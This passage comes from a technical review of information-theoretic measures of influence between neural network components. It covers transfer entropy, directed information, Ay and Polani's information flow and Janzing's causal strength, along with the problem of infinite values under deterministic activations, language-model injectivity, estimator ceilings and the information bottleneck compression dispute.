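| AND, OR and their variants | 8 | 0.81 | 0.31 and 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| XOR and its inverse | 2 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 |

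The sum is correct for only six gates, and in those at most one input matters. The missing amount is synergy minus redundancy (S − R), so the sum could also be correct because the two cancel. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami then replaced one input with the output's previous value. For an AND gate, this assigned 0.5 bits to the external input and 0.31 bits to the output's past, although the two inputs play equal roles. For XOR, it assigned the whole bit to the external input.

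To find out how much this matters in working circuits, they evolved small networks of such gates to detect motion or locate sounds. Transfer entropy missed some causal connections and indicated others that did not exist, and the size of the error depended strongly on the task.

Whether the conditioned values for XOR are wrong depends on what the analyst wants to know. With fair, independent inputs, the conditioned value equals the share of cases in which flipping that input would flip the output, which is all cases for XOR and half for AND. Someone who plans to change one activation and leave the others alone would want this number. The pairwise value, which is zero for XOR, instead shows whether setting one input changes how often the output is 1.

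This agreement depends on the inputs. *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy* (Kořenek, Sanda and Hlinka, 2025) calculates the values for an XOR gate whose inputs are 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.8. The conditioned values are 0.88 and 0.72 bits, and the pairwise values are 0.24 and 0.08 bits. Flipping either input always flips the output, so the difference between the inputs comes only from how variable they are. If the two inputs are always equal, the output is always 0 and every value is zero, although flipping either input alone would still change the output. Components of a trained network often vary together, so this last case matters more for them than independent coin flips do.

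Kořenek and colleagues propose to remove both redundancy and synergy by taking the minimum over all possible conditioning sets:

optimally conditioned transfer entropy = minimum over S of I(X ; Y | S)

where S can be any selection of the other candidate sources, including none. A source counts as a cause only if no such selection reduces its information about the target to zero. In the XOR example with fair inputs, each source gets 0 bits but the pair gets 1 bit. Kořenek and colleagues represent this as a "hyperlink" from the pair to the target.

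Unlike an ordinary network diagram, the proposal distinguishes joint influence from separate influence. But it gives an XOR input a value of zero even though changing that input would always change the output, so it would be a poor guide for someone choosing a single component to change. It also requires many comparisons, because with 998 other attention heads as candidates, there are 2^998 possible conditioning sets.

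### Information about a message

Researchers sometimes measure how much information a component has about a particular variable, called the message, rather than about another component. The message might be the correct answer or a person's gender. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) defines such a measure as the largest conditional mutual information between the message and the component's activation, over all selections of other components in the same layer to condition on. The paper gives two counterexamples showing that this measure doesn't always predict the effect of removing a component.

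In the first case, a component's activation is strongly correlated with the message, but its outgoing weights are all zero. The component can have as much information about the message as any other, but removing it doesn't change the output. Directed information from this component to the output could still be high if the output depends on the message through another route. Conditioning on the components that do feed the output would correctly reduce the directed information to zero. An analyst could also see from the weights that this component has no effect, but a component with very small outgoing weights would be harder to recognise.

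The second counterexample is a gate. A neuron receives a binary message M and a control signal W with equal weights, and outputs their sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. When W is 0, the output is M. When W is below −1, the output is 0 whatever M is. W is independent of M, so its measured information about it is zero. Suppose M is a fair coin flip and W is 0 or −2 with equal probability. The output then carries 0.31 bits of information about M. Removing the control signal, so that W is always 0, raises this to 1 bit.

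Here directed information between components does better than a measure tied to the message. The gate works like an AND gate, so the directed information from W to the output is 0.31 bits, or 0.5 bits when conditioned on M. But we can't tell from either number whether W controls the passage of M or adds a signal of its own. Venkatesh and colleagues concluded that theoretical guarantees would be hard to find, so they tested their measure by pruning trained networks.

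### Building the intervention into the measure

Ay and Polani's measure, information flow, replaces the observed probabilities in mutual information with probabilities under intervention. In the simplest version, an experimenter sets A to random values, choosing each value as often as it normally occurs. The flow from A to B is the mutual information between the chosen values and the resulting values of B. Because the experimenter chooses A at random, a common cause can no longer make A and B correlate.

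To measure direct influence, the experimenter also holds other variables S at fixed values:

flow = Σ p(s) p(a | do s) p(b | do a, do s) log₂ [ p(b | do a, do s) / Σ p(a′ | do s) p(b | do a′, do s) ]

The outer sum runs over s, a and b, and the inner one over a′. The expression has the form of conditional mutual information, with interventions in place of observations. Ay and Polani compare the method to tracing a river with dye, except that information flows don't add up the way water flows do.

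In one of their examples, X and Y both copy a fair coin flip W, and Z is the XOR of X and Y. X and Y share 1 bit of mutual information, but the flow from X to Y is zero. Z is always 0, so W provides no information about it. If an experimenter holds Y fixed, however, W determines Z through X, and the flow from W to Z is 1 bit. In a second example, X and Y again copy the same coin flip, and Z copies X. The flow from X to Z with Y held fixed is 1 bit. If Z copies X only when X and Y agree, and is random otherwise, this flow falls to 0.31 bits. The recordings are the same in both cases because X and Y never differ unless someone intervenes.

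Janzing and colleagues intervene on a connection rather than a variable. To measure the strength of the arrow from X to Y, they cut it and feed the open end with an independent random value of X, drawn from its usual distribution. Everything else that depends on X continues to receive the real value. Causal strength is the relative entropy between the original joint distribution and the one after cutting. If Z stands for the other direct causes of Y, it is

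strength = Σ P(x,y,z) log₂ [ P(y | x,z) / Σ P(y | x′,z) P(x′) ]

where the inner sum runs over the replacement values x′. Janzing and colleagues chose this definition because it meets five conditions that they consider natural, though they don't claim that every reasonable measure must meet them:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the causal diagram without those arrows can still account for the observed dependencies.
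- If X is the only cause of Y and no common cause links them, the strength equals their mutual information.
- The strength depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes.
- The strength is at least the conditional mutual information between X and Y, given the other direct causes of Y.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every part of that set.

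In the example of mutual copying, the second and third conditions require a value of 1 bit, but transfer entropy and directed information both give zero.

Information flow fails the third condition. Suppose Y is the XOR of X and Z, and X is a copy of Z. If an experimenter holds Z fixed, X is fixed too, so the flow from X to Y is zero. If Z is instead a copy of X, holding Z fixed leaves X free to vary, and the flow is 1 bit. Y responds to its inputs in the same way in both systems, and causal strength is 1 bit in both.

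Janzing and colleagues also derived how causal strength relates to conditional mutual information:

strength = I(X ; Y | Z) + D( P(Y | Z) ‖ P_cut(Y | Z) )

P_cut is the distribution after cutting, and the last term is never negative. If X and Z are independent, the last term is zero, so conditional mutual information measures the strength correctly. If Z almost determines X, the conditional mutual information is close to zero and the last term accounts for nearly all the strength.

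An experimenter can cut the connection from component A to component B by running the neural network on two inputs, then giving B the activation of A from the second input and everything else from the first. If B is deterministic and has a limited number of possible values, causal strength is the average of −log₂ of the probability that B keeps its original value. For XOR with fair inputs, this probability is one half and the strength is 1 bit. If B is continuous, the probability is usually zero and the strength is infinite.

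We can compare the measures using two sources, X and Z, each a fair coin flip. The sources are either independent or both copies of a third coin. All values are in bits and refer to the influence of X on the target.

| Target | Sources | Pairwise | Conditioned on Z | Optimally conditioned | Information flow with Z fixed | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies X | Independent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
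| X AND Z | Independent | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X XOR Z | Independent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies X | Identical | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies Z | Identical | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X XOR Z | Identical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the two measures based on intervention distinguish a target that copies X from one that copies Z when the sources are identical. They depend on how the target responds to combinations of X and Z that never occur naturally, so recordings alone are not enough. These responses can be measured in a trained network, but they may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

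Causal strength can also miss influence. Janzing and colleagues describe a decoder that takes the majority vote of several copies of one bit. With three copies, cutting any one connection has no effect, because the other two still form a majority. Each connection has a strength of zero, although all three together have a strength of 1 bit. Experimenters would have to cut several connections at once to find this influence, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of connections.

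Later work raises two more objections. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) argues that a causal measure is most useful when it answers a causal question that is easy to interpret. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out that the strength of an arrow does not distinguish between information the source inherited from its own causes and information that arose at the source. In a deterministic network, the source inherits all the information that varies between inputs.

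### Prediction as a separate aim

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, defend transfer entropy by distinguishing how much knowing the source helps to predict the target from how much changing the source would alter the target. They argue that transfer entropy correctly measures the first and information flow the second. James and colleagues likewise accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty and object only to interpreting it as a flow.

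Lizier and Prokopenko compared the two measures on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold a 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its own last value and those of its two neighbours. The rule they chose produces a regular background pattern crossed by moving structures called gliders. In the background, transfer entropy was almost zero because each cell's past predicted its future, but information flow was strong because changing a neighbour would have changed the cell. In the gliders, transfer entropy was high, while information flow was about the same as in the background, so only transfer entropy located the gliders.

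The average information flow from a cell to its right-hand neighbour was 0.523 bits. With 16 past values of the target, the pairwise transfer entropy was 0.080 bits, and conditioning on the target's other neighbour raised it to 0.193 bits. When Lizier and Prokopenko kept this conditioning but used only the target's last value, the only past value that directly affects its next one, the transfer entropy was 0.521 bits, almost the same as the information flow. A long history is best for measuring predictive gain, but they recommend including only the direct causes when approximating causal effect.

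This is encouraging for artificial networks, since the automaton is deterministic and a network's wiring diagram shows which components feed which. But each cell in the automaton has only three inputs, and the automaton produced enough combinations of them to reveal the rule. Lizier and Prokopenko warn that missing combinations can make the approximation badly wrong, and give the example of a short circuit that causes a fire only when flammable material is nearby. If an observer never sees the two together without another cause of fire also being present, transfer entropy will not reveal that short circuits cause fires.

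Lizier and Prokopenko also measured transfer entropy between cells two places apart, too far for one to affect the other in a single step. The pairwise value was often positive, because the distant cell was correlated with the neighbour that did have an effect. They therefore recommend first using interventions to establish which sources affect a target, and only then using transfer entropy to measure how much each source helps to predict it.

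## What is the exact value when activations are deterministic?

The transfer entropies in Lizier and Prokopenko's deterministic cellular automaton were finite. But the exact directed information between two parts of a trained deterministic network can be finite, infinite, the same for every pair of layers, or zero, depending mainly on which inputs the network receives and which other components the analyst conditions on.

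In a single pass, the simplest setting, the pairwise value is ordinary mutual information and the conditioned value is conditional mutual information.

### Discrete activations

If a target has only b possible values, no source can provide more than log₂ b bits about it. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, gives as examples binary and ternary networks, whose neurons have two or three possible outputs, and a classifier's final choice of class. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, the limit is 9.97 bits.

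Determinism even makes the calculation easier. If X and the other inputs Z together fix Y, then H(Y|X,Z) is zero and

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z)

The conditioned value is simply the uncertainty about Y that remains when Z is known.

Suppose a neuron outputs 1 if 2·X₁ + X₂ + X₃ is at least 2, and 0 otherwise, and the three inputs are independent fair coin flips. The output is 1 when X₁ is 1 or when X₂ and X₃ are both 1. The pairwise value is 0.549 bits from X₁ and 0.049 bits from each of the other two. If X₂ and X₃ are known, the output is still uncertain in three of the four cases, so the conditioned value from X₁ is 0.75 bits. X₂ affects the output only if X₁ is 0 and X₃ is 1, so its conditioned value is 0.25 bits, and the same holds for X₃ by symmetry. Both the pairwise and conditioned values rank the inputs correctly by weight, even though there is no noise.

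### Other inputs as noise

Continuous activations can have finite values too. Let Y = 2·X₁ + X₂, where the inputs are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The variance of Y is 4 + 1 = 5. For someone who knows X₁, only X₂ is uncertain, so the remaining variance is 1. For someone who knows X₂, it is 4. The pairwise values are

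I(X₁;Y) = ½ log₂(5/1) = 1.161 bits

I(X₂;Y) = ½ log₂(5/4) = 0.161 bits

Y has no noise of its own, but each input acts as noise for an observer of the other. The values rank the inputs correctly by the size of their weights, and this holds for any number of independent standard normal inputs. The value for an input with weight w is ½ log₂[S/(S − w²)], where S is the sum of all the squared weights, so it rises with the size of w. Passing the weighted sum through a strictly increasing function, such as tanh, doesn't change the value, because the output still determines the sum.

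The values shrink quickly as inputs are added. With 1,000 inputs of equal weight, each provides 0.0007 bits. If one of them has ten times the weight of the others, it provides 0.069 bits.

The order is reliable only if the inputs are independent. Suppose a third neuron, X₃, has no connection to Y but correlates at 0.9 with X₁, perhaps because both respond to the same image feature. The pairwise value from X₃ to Y is 0.753 bits, more than four times the value from X₂, which does affect Y.

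### Infinite values

Conditioning on the other inputs removes the false link from X₃, whose value falls to zero once X₁ and X₂ are known, but it also makes the values of the two real inputs infinite. If X₂ is already known, learning X₁ reduces the error variance in predicting Y from 4 to 0. If X₁ is already known, learning X₂ reduces it from 1 to 0. The Gaussian formula divides the first variance by the second, so both values are infinite. Each further decimal place of X₁ determines another decimal place of Y, which adds 3.32 bits, and the decimal places never end. The value is infinite whether the weight is 2 or 0.000001.

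Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, proved a general result that requires neither a bell curve nor a weighted sum. It applies to a target whose next value is a fixed function of its own present value and the source's. The transfer entropy is infinite if, for a set of present target values with positive probability, the possible next values include an "atomless continuum". This is a range of values that together have positive probability, although each single value has probability zero. If the target's present value always fixes its next one, the transfer entropy is zero. Bian and Bollt call this a zero-infinity dichotomy. Discrete variables don't meet the continuity condition, so their transfer entropy can be between zero and infinity.

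To prove this, Bian and Bollt show that conditional mutual information is an average of ordinary mutual informations, one for each value of the conditioning variable. The average is therefore infinite if these mutual informations are infinite with positive probability.

When Y = f(X) and Y is continuous, the mutual information between X and Y is infinite. Mutual information is the relative entropy between the actual distribution of pairs (X, Y) and the distribution they would have if X and Y were drawn independently. The actual pairs all lie on the curve Y = f(X). An independently drawn pair has zero probability of landing on that curve, because for any given X only one value of Y lies on it. Relative entropy is infinite when the first distribution gives positive probability to a set that has zero probability under the second.

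Bian and Bollt compare two rules for combining numbers u and v between 0 and 1. The first keeps the fractional part of u + v, and the second keeps the fractional part of 100(u + v). Knowing u and v to within 0.01 narrows the first result to a range of 0.02 but gives no information about the second. More information should therefore flow under the first rule, yet the transfer entropy is infinite under both. They conclude that the exact value shows only whether information flows.

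The same argument applies to conditioned directed information, because the proof allows any conditioning variable, including the target's whole past and all its other inputs. One infinite term makes the whole sum infinite. The argument also covers ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Their positive outputs form a continuum, so the conditioned value is infinite if the neuron is sometimes active while the source varies continuously. An infinite value shows only that the source influences the target, which adds nothing if the network's wiring is already known.

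Computers store each activation in a limited number of bits, often 16 or 32, so the directed information is never infinite in practice. But if it is finite only because of this limit, its value reflects the number format more than the network.

### From the input to whole layers

Much of the research on exact values concerns the mutual information between a network's input and one of its layers. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this mutual information is infinite if the input is continuous and the activation functions are strictly monotone, as tanh is. It is infinite even for a layer with fewer neurons than the one before, because a deterministic network can encode its input in arbitrarily fine differences between activations.

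*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proved this for almost every choice of weights, provided that at least part of the input distribution has a continuous density. The theorem also covers leaky ReLU, which has a slight slope where ordinary ReLU is flat. Ordinary ReLU and step functions can be exceptions. If the inputs fall into separate clusters and every neuron's output is constant within each cluster, the layer has only a few possible states and the value is finite.

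If the input reaches layer B only through layer A, then A provides at least as much information about B as the input does. The mutual information between A and B is therefore infinite too.

### The same value everywhere

Now suppose there are only n possible inputs, all equally likely, and no two of them produce the same activations in a layer. The layer's activations then determine the input, so their entropy is log₂ n bits. Any two such layers also determine each other, so their mutual information is log₂ n bits, whether they are adjacent or at opposite ends of the network.

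Goldfeld and colleagues apply this to a small tanh network that other researchers had studied with 4,096 equally likely inputs. For almost any weights, every layer has exactly 12 bits of information about the input, so the value stays the same throughout training. The earlier studies had reported that it changed, which Goldfeld and colleagues attribute to estimation error.

Single neurons with continuous outputs usually behave in the same way. A tanh neuron gives the same output for two different images only if its two weighted sums are equal, which happens for practically no choice of weights. In the example Y = 2·X₁ + X₂, suppose the only possible inputs are 1,000 pairs of values drawn once from the normal distribution. X₁, X₂ and Y each identify the pair, so both pairwise values are 9.97 bits instead of 1.161 and 0.161. A neuron with no connection to Y would also score 9.97 bits if its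 output identified the pair. The exact value therefore depends on whether the analyst treats the recorded inputs as the whole population or as a sample from a continuous one.

The exact value can differ between ReLU target neurons, but these differences don't help rank sources. If a target is inactive for half of 1,024 equally likely inputs and has a different positive output for each of the others, its entropy is 5.5 bits. Every source that identifies the input provides exactly 5.5 bits about the target, and that number depends on how often the target is active.

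### Language models lose nothing

Language models have finitely many possible inputs when text length is limited, because each token comes from a fixed vocabulary. They might seem to discard much of the text as they process it, because attention averages over many tokens and normalization removes the overall scale of a vector.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that they almost never do. A function is injective if different inputs always produce different outputs. The theorem concerns the vector that a standard transformer language model computes at the last token of a prompt. With probability one, any two different prompts produce different vectors, under three conditions:

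- The developers draw the initial weights at random from a continuous distribution.
- They train the model for a finite number of gradient descent steps, each with a step size between 0 and 1.
- The model's operations are real-analytic, an especially strong form of smoothness. The activation functions tanh and GELU qualify, but ReLU does not.

The proof treats the squared distance between the vectors for two given prompts as a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts the same vector with probability zero. A training step changes the weights smoothly and, apart from negligible exceptions, cannot map a region of positive volume to one of zero volume, so the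 probability remains zero after any finite number of steps.

Someone could deliberately build a model with collisions, for example by giving two tokens the same initial vector. To see whether collisions occur in practice, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors for 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six language models. They counted two vectors as identical if the distance between them was below 0.000001, and found no such pair. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest, added every possible next token to each, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. They also found none when they stored the weights with only 4 or 8 bits each, which the theorem does not cover.

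The last vector identifies the prompt and is a function of any earlier layer's activations at all positions, so those activations must also identify the prompt. The exact mutual information between any two layers is therefore the entropy of the prompt. Since this value is the same for every pair, it can't be used to compare whole layers.

Directed information also fails to distinguish between pairs of layers when token positions are used as time steps. When a model processes a finished text, one layer's activations up to the current position identify all the tokens so far, and these tokens determine the other layer's current activation. The directed information from any earlier layer to any later one is therefore the entropy of the text. If each token has on average 3 bits of uncertainty given the preceding ones, a text of 1,000 tokens gives 3,000 bits for every such pair. Transfer entropy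 is zero for every pair of layers in both directions, because it leaves out the source's current activation and the target's past activations already identify all the earlier tokens.

The theorem does not cover individual attention heads or neurons, which may well lose information. Information that is preserved exactly also need not be usable. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, agrees that language models are invertible on any practical set of inputs, but tested how much of a text a second network could learn to recover from the last token's vector. For texts of 512 tokens, the second network recovered 5.0% of the tokens from a transformer trained to predict the next token, 4.7% from an untrained one, and 33.5% from one trained to reproduce its input.

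Nikolaou and colleagues, by contrast, recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small. But their prompts were only 20 tokens long, and their method used the activations at every position and tested candidate tokens on the model itself. The two results are compatible because a single vector can identify a text exactly through differences too fine or too entangled for a trained decoder to recover the text from them. Exact mutual information counts these differences in full, even though the model's later layers may not use them either.

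### Sources that other components make redundant

In the earlier case of two identical neurons, A and A′, only A is connected to the target B. If B = 3·A + C, where A and C are independent standard normal variables, the pairwise values from A and A′ are again equal, at ½ log₂ 10 = 1.661 bits, and their conditioned values are again zero. But the conditioned value from C is infinite. The connection with a weight of 3 therefore gets the lowest possible value, and the one with a weight of 1 gets the highest.

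The result is also unstable. If A′ differs from A by a tiny continuous amount, A has information of its own again, and its conditioned value jumps from zero to infinity.

The table gives the values for Y = 2·X₁ + X₂, in bits, with four different sets of inputs:

| Inputs | From X₁ | From X₂ | From X₁ given X₂ | From X₂ given X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fair coin flips | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
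| Independent standard normal | 1.161 | 0.161 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 1,000 fixed pairs | 9.97 | 9.97 | 0 | 0 |
| X₂ an exact copy of X₁, standard normal | Infinite | Infinite | 0 | 0 |

Only the pairwise values for independent normal inputs reflect the weights. When the inputs are coin flips, Y can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each outcome determines both flips, so the two inputs get the same value.

A source is redundant whenever the other components jointly determine it. This doesn't require exact copies, which may be rare in trained networks. Suppose a layer of 1,000 tanh neurons receives only 100 numbers. The outputs of 100 neurons generally determine those numbers, and therefore the outputs of the other 900. Each neuron is then redundant given the other 999, so all 1,000 conditioned values are zero.

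In any deterministic network, a neuron's inputs determine its output, so the directed information from the neuron to every target is also zero after conditioning on the earlier layers that contain those inputs. An analyst who records every component and conditions on all of them will therefore find almost no influence.

### The positivity assumption

The theory of directed information graphs excludes deterministic activations by assumption. In these graphs, each node is a process, and an arrow runs from one process to another if the directed information between them, conditioned on all the other processes, is above zero. Quinn, Kiyavash and Coleman (2012), in *Directed Information Graphs*, proved that the arrows into a process come from the smallest set of sources that fully accounts for its behaviour, and that this set is unique. The proof requires strict causality, which means that the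 present values of the processes are independent of one another given the complete past of all of them, and positivity, which means that every combination of values has a probability above zero. *Bounded Degree Approximations of Stochastic Networks* (2015) states the theorem with the same two conditions.

Quinn and colleagues explain that positivity avoids degenerate cases that arise from purely deterministic relationships. In their example, X is a sequence of independent normal values, Z repeats the previous value of X, and Y is the previous value of Z plus independent noise. The graph has an arrow from X to Z but lacks the expected arrow from Z to Y, because X's past and Z's past each make the other redundant for predicting Y. Y therefore appears to be independent, even though the pairwise value from Z to Y is half a bit if X and the noise both have a variance of 1. Quinn and colleagues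 consider this arguably worse than not knowing which of the two sources to choose.

A trained network violates both conditions. A neuron's inputs determine its output, so any combination of those inputs with a different output has probability zero. If the time steps are token positions, strict causality fails too, because each new token affects many components at the same step.

Positivity is sufficient for a correct graph but not necessary. The threshold neuron with three coin flips violates positivity, since 8 of the 16 combinations of inputs and output never occur. Its conditioned values were still positive and in the right order. Its inputs were independent of one another, whereas the graph is wrong when sources determine each other, as they often do in a network where everything depends on the same input.

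### Deterministic dynamics

The target's own past can make a source redundant as well, as with the two components that copy each other. This happens in many deterministic systems that change over time. Suppose X and Y follow the rules

X_(t+1) = f(X_t)

Y_(t+1) = g(Y_t) + c·X_t

where f and g are fixed functions and c is not zero. X drives Y, and Y has no effect on X. But someone who knows the rules and two successive values of Y can subtract g(Y_(t−1)) from Y_t, divide by c and obtain X_(t−1). Applying f gives X_t, and from this the next value of Y follows exactly. With two or more past values of Y, the transfer entropy from X to Y is therefore zero, however large c is. With only one past value, it is infinite by Bian and Bollt's theorem if that value leaves a continuum of possibilities for the next one.

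Floris Takens proved a far more general result in 1981. Under mild conditions, one can reconstruct the state of a whole deterministic system from enough past values of one variable. In 2012, the ecologist George Sugihara and colleagues used this result to object to Granger causality. As *Causal decomposition in the mutual causation system* explains, Granger's method assumes that cause and effect are separable, so that leaving out the cause's history removes the information it carries. In a nonlinear deterministic system, that information remains in the effect's history.

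Sugihara and colleagues proposed convergent cross mapping, which reverses the test by estimating the cause from the effect. If X drives Y, the history of Y contains traces of X, so an analyst should be able to estimate X from Y, and more accurately as the recording gets longer. According to *Advances in causal discovery methods for ecological time series*, this has become the main alternative to Granger causality in ecology.

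Defenders of Granger causality accept the basic point. According to *Causalized convergent cross-mapping and its approximate equivalence with directed information*, Granger himself recognised the problem. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* lists deterministic dynamics first among four situations in which his method can fail, and adds that the signal can be very weak even when there is a little randomness. But cross mapping also has strong requirements. *Inferring causation from time series in Earth system sciences* notes that the analyst must show that the data come from a recoverable deterministic attractor, the set of states into which the system settles, and describes cross mapping as complementary to the statistical methods. A defender could also follow Lizier and Prokopenko and argue that zero is the correct value for a measure of prediction, because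 X adds nothing to what the past of Y already predicts.

In a language model, the objection applies most clearly when the model always picks the most probable next token, because the prompt then determines the whole response. If a layer's past activations identify the prompt, no source can improve the prediction of that layer, so every term of the directed information is zero from the start of the response, even though the components still affect one another at every step. The objection is weaker when tokens are sampled or come from outside the model, since each token adds new uncertainty. Cross mapping would probably not solve the problem, because components that identify the same input can be estimated from one another whether or not they are connected.

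In *Information flow and causality as rigorous notions ab initio*, Liang (2015) defines a measure designed for both deterministic and random systems. The measure is the entropy of the target's next value minus what that entropy would be if the source were frozen during the step. Liang proved that it is zero if the target's update rule does not involve the source.

Suppose the target's next value is twice its present value plus the source's present value, and both present values are independent standard normal variables. The transfer entropy from the source is infinite because the two present values determine the next one exactly. Liang's formula compares the variance of the next value, 5, with its variance without the source term, 4, and gives 0.161 bits, the same as the pairwise value from X₂ in the earlier example. Liang's measure can also be negative. If the two present values have a correlation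 of −0.9, they partly cancel, so the variance of the next value is only 1.4 and the measure is −0.757 bits, although the source has the same weight as before.

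## What do estimators report on deterministic activations, and can they be repaired?

Estimators almost always report a finite number of bits, even when the exact directed information is infinite, because they work with a limited number of samples stored at limited precision. The reported value depends largely on settings such as the bin width, the number of samples or the length of training. Researchers have proposed several repairs that make the exact value finite, but each measures something slightly different.

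### Why the printed number is finite

Suppose neuron B copies neuron A exactly, and A's activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their mutual information is infinite, but an analyst who sorts both activations into m equal bins will estimate it as log₂ m bits, because A's bin identifies B's bin. The estimate is 3.32 bits with 10 bins, 6.64 with 100 and 9.97 with 1,000. It also can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of samples, so 1,000 samples give at most 9.97 bits, however narrow the bins are.

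Nearest-neighbour estimators have no bins, but they have a similar ceiling. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, derived it for a common version of the method. For two single numbers, N samples and K neighbours, the estimate is at most

ψ(N) − ψ(K) − 1/K

in nats. With 10,000 samples, this is 12.7 bits for K = 1 and 10.8 bits for K = 5. Near-ties bring the estimate below the ceiling. These are samples whose target activations almost agree although their source activations differ. If B is the absolute value of A, and A is symmetric around zero, every value of B can come from two values of A. Each sample then has about twice as many close neighbours in B, which lowers the estimate by about 1 bit. The exact value is infinite with or without the near-ties.

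The conditioned version also depends on the number of samples. For the earlier example Y = 2·X₁ + X₂, a rough calculation for large samples gives ½ log₂(N/2K) bits from X₁ given X₂, and 1 bit less from X₂ given X₁. With K = 5, the values are about 5.0 and 4.0 bits for 10,000 samples, and 8.3 and 7.3 bits for a million. The input with the larger weight gets the larger value, but both values keep growing as the number of samples increases.

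Gao and colleagues also proved that the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the true mutual information. For two scalar variables, it roughly doubles with each extra bit. The method assumes the data are spread evenly within the small box around each point, but when the variables are strongly dependent, the data lie along a thin line through the box. Strong links are therefore harder to measure than weak ones, which is a serious drawback when the goal is to find the strongest.

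Their correction replaces the box with a narrower, rotated one that fits the neighbours more closely. In a linear example with five variables, the ordinary estimate had not converged after 100,000 samples, while the corrected one needed 100. They also ranked pairs of health and economic statistics by mutual information, then hid close to 90% of the data and ranked the pairs again. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.4 for the ordinary estimator and 0.7 for the corrected one. But the correction is meant for relationships with a little noise. If the points lie exactly on a straight line, the rotated box has no width and the corrected estimate is infinite, apart from rounding error.

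Neural estimators face a different limit. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered methods that guarantee a lower bound with high confidence for any distributions. When such a method is used to bound the relative entropy D(P‖Q) from N samples of Q, the guaranteed bound will rarely exceed log₂ N bits, even if P is known exactly. For 10,000 samples, this limit is 13.3 bits.

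To prove this, they replace Q with a mixture that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. The relative entropy between P and the mixture is at most log₂ N. But N samples from the mixture have at least a one in four chance of including no draws from P, and then they look just like samples from Q. A method that often reported more than log₂ N for Q would therefore be wrong too often for the mixture. For mutual information estimated from samples alone, their theorem gives a looser limit of 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is 33.8 bits for 10,000 samples. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples.

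These limits apply to what a method can guarantee, but its software can still output a larger estimate. In the Donsker-Varadhan formula, a network that gives every true pair the maximum score and every random pair zero produces an estimate equal to that maximum. With a deterministic link, the network can tell true pairs from random ones, so more training can keep raising the scores. The result depends on training length, network size and any cap on the scores. DINE subtracts one such estimate from another, so its result is not a lower bound. If the source and the target's past together fully determine a continuous target, the exact value of DINE's first term is infinite.

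McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies separately and subtracting them, which avoids their ceiling but doesn't guarantee that the result is an upper or lower bound on the true value. This doesn't solve the problem for deterministic activations, because the conditional entropy of a continuous target is negative infinity when the source determines the target. The estimate then depends on how narrow a distribution the fitted model can represent.

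In generalized linear models, the fitted weights can diverge. *The problem of perfect predictors in statistical spike train models* (2021) describes this problem for a neuron that never fires while a certain input is active. The fit keeps improving as that input's weight goes towards minus infinity, so no best weight exists, and the software reports whatever large negative value it had reached when it stopped. Possible remedies include fixing the weight in advance, changing the model, and leaving out the input, though leaving it out may remove the strongest influence on the neuron.

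The estimated information is safer than the weight in this case, because a target that either fires or doesn't has at most 1 bit of entropy per step. A continuous target has no such limit. If a linear model predicts it perfectly, the only remaining error comes from rounding, so the Gaussian formula gives a value that reflects the computer's numerical precision, roughly 50 bits with 64-bit numbers and about half that with 32-bit numbers.

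### The dispute over compression

A well-known dispute in deep learning shows how much these settings matter. According to Naftali Tishby's information bottleneck theory, a good internal representation keeps the information in the input that is relevant to the answer and discards the rest. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested this on the small tanh network with 4,096 inputs mentioned earlier. They sorted each neuron's activations into 30 bins and measured the layers' information throughout training. The layers first gained information about the correct answer in a fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a longer compression phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby suggested that compression explains why trained networks perform well on new data.

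Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, recount what followed. Andrew Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU neurons and 100 bins, and found no compression. They attributed the original result to tanh neurons saturating, with outputs piling up near −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on the public peer-review site that "the authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and presented a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression. Another group then found both phases in a ReLU network using its own estimator. Of the 20 sets of experiments in Geiger's review, 6 showed compression, 5 did not and 9 had mixed results.

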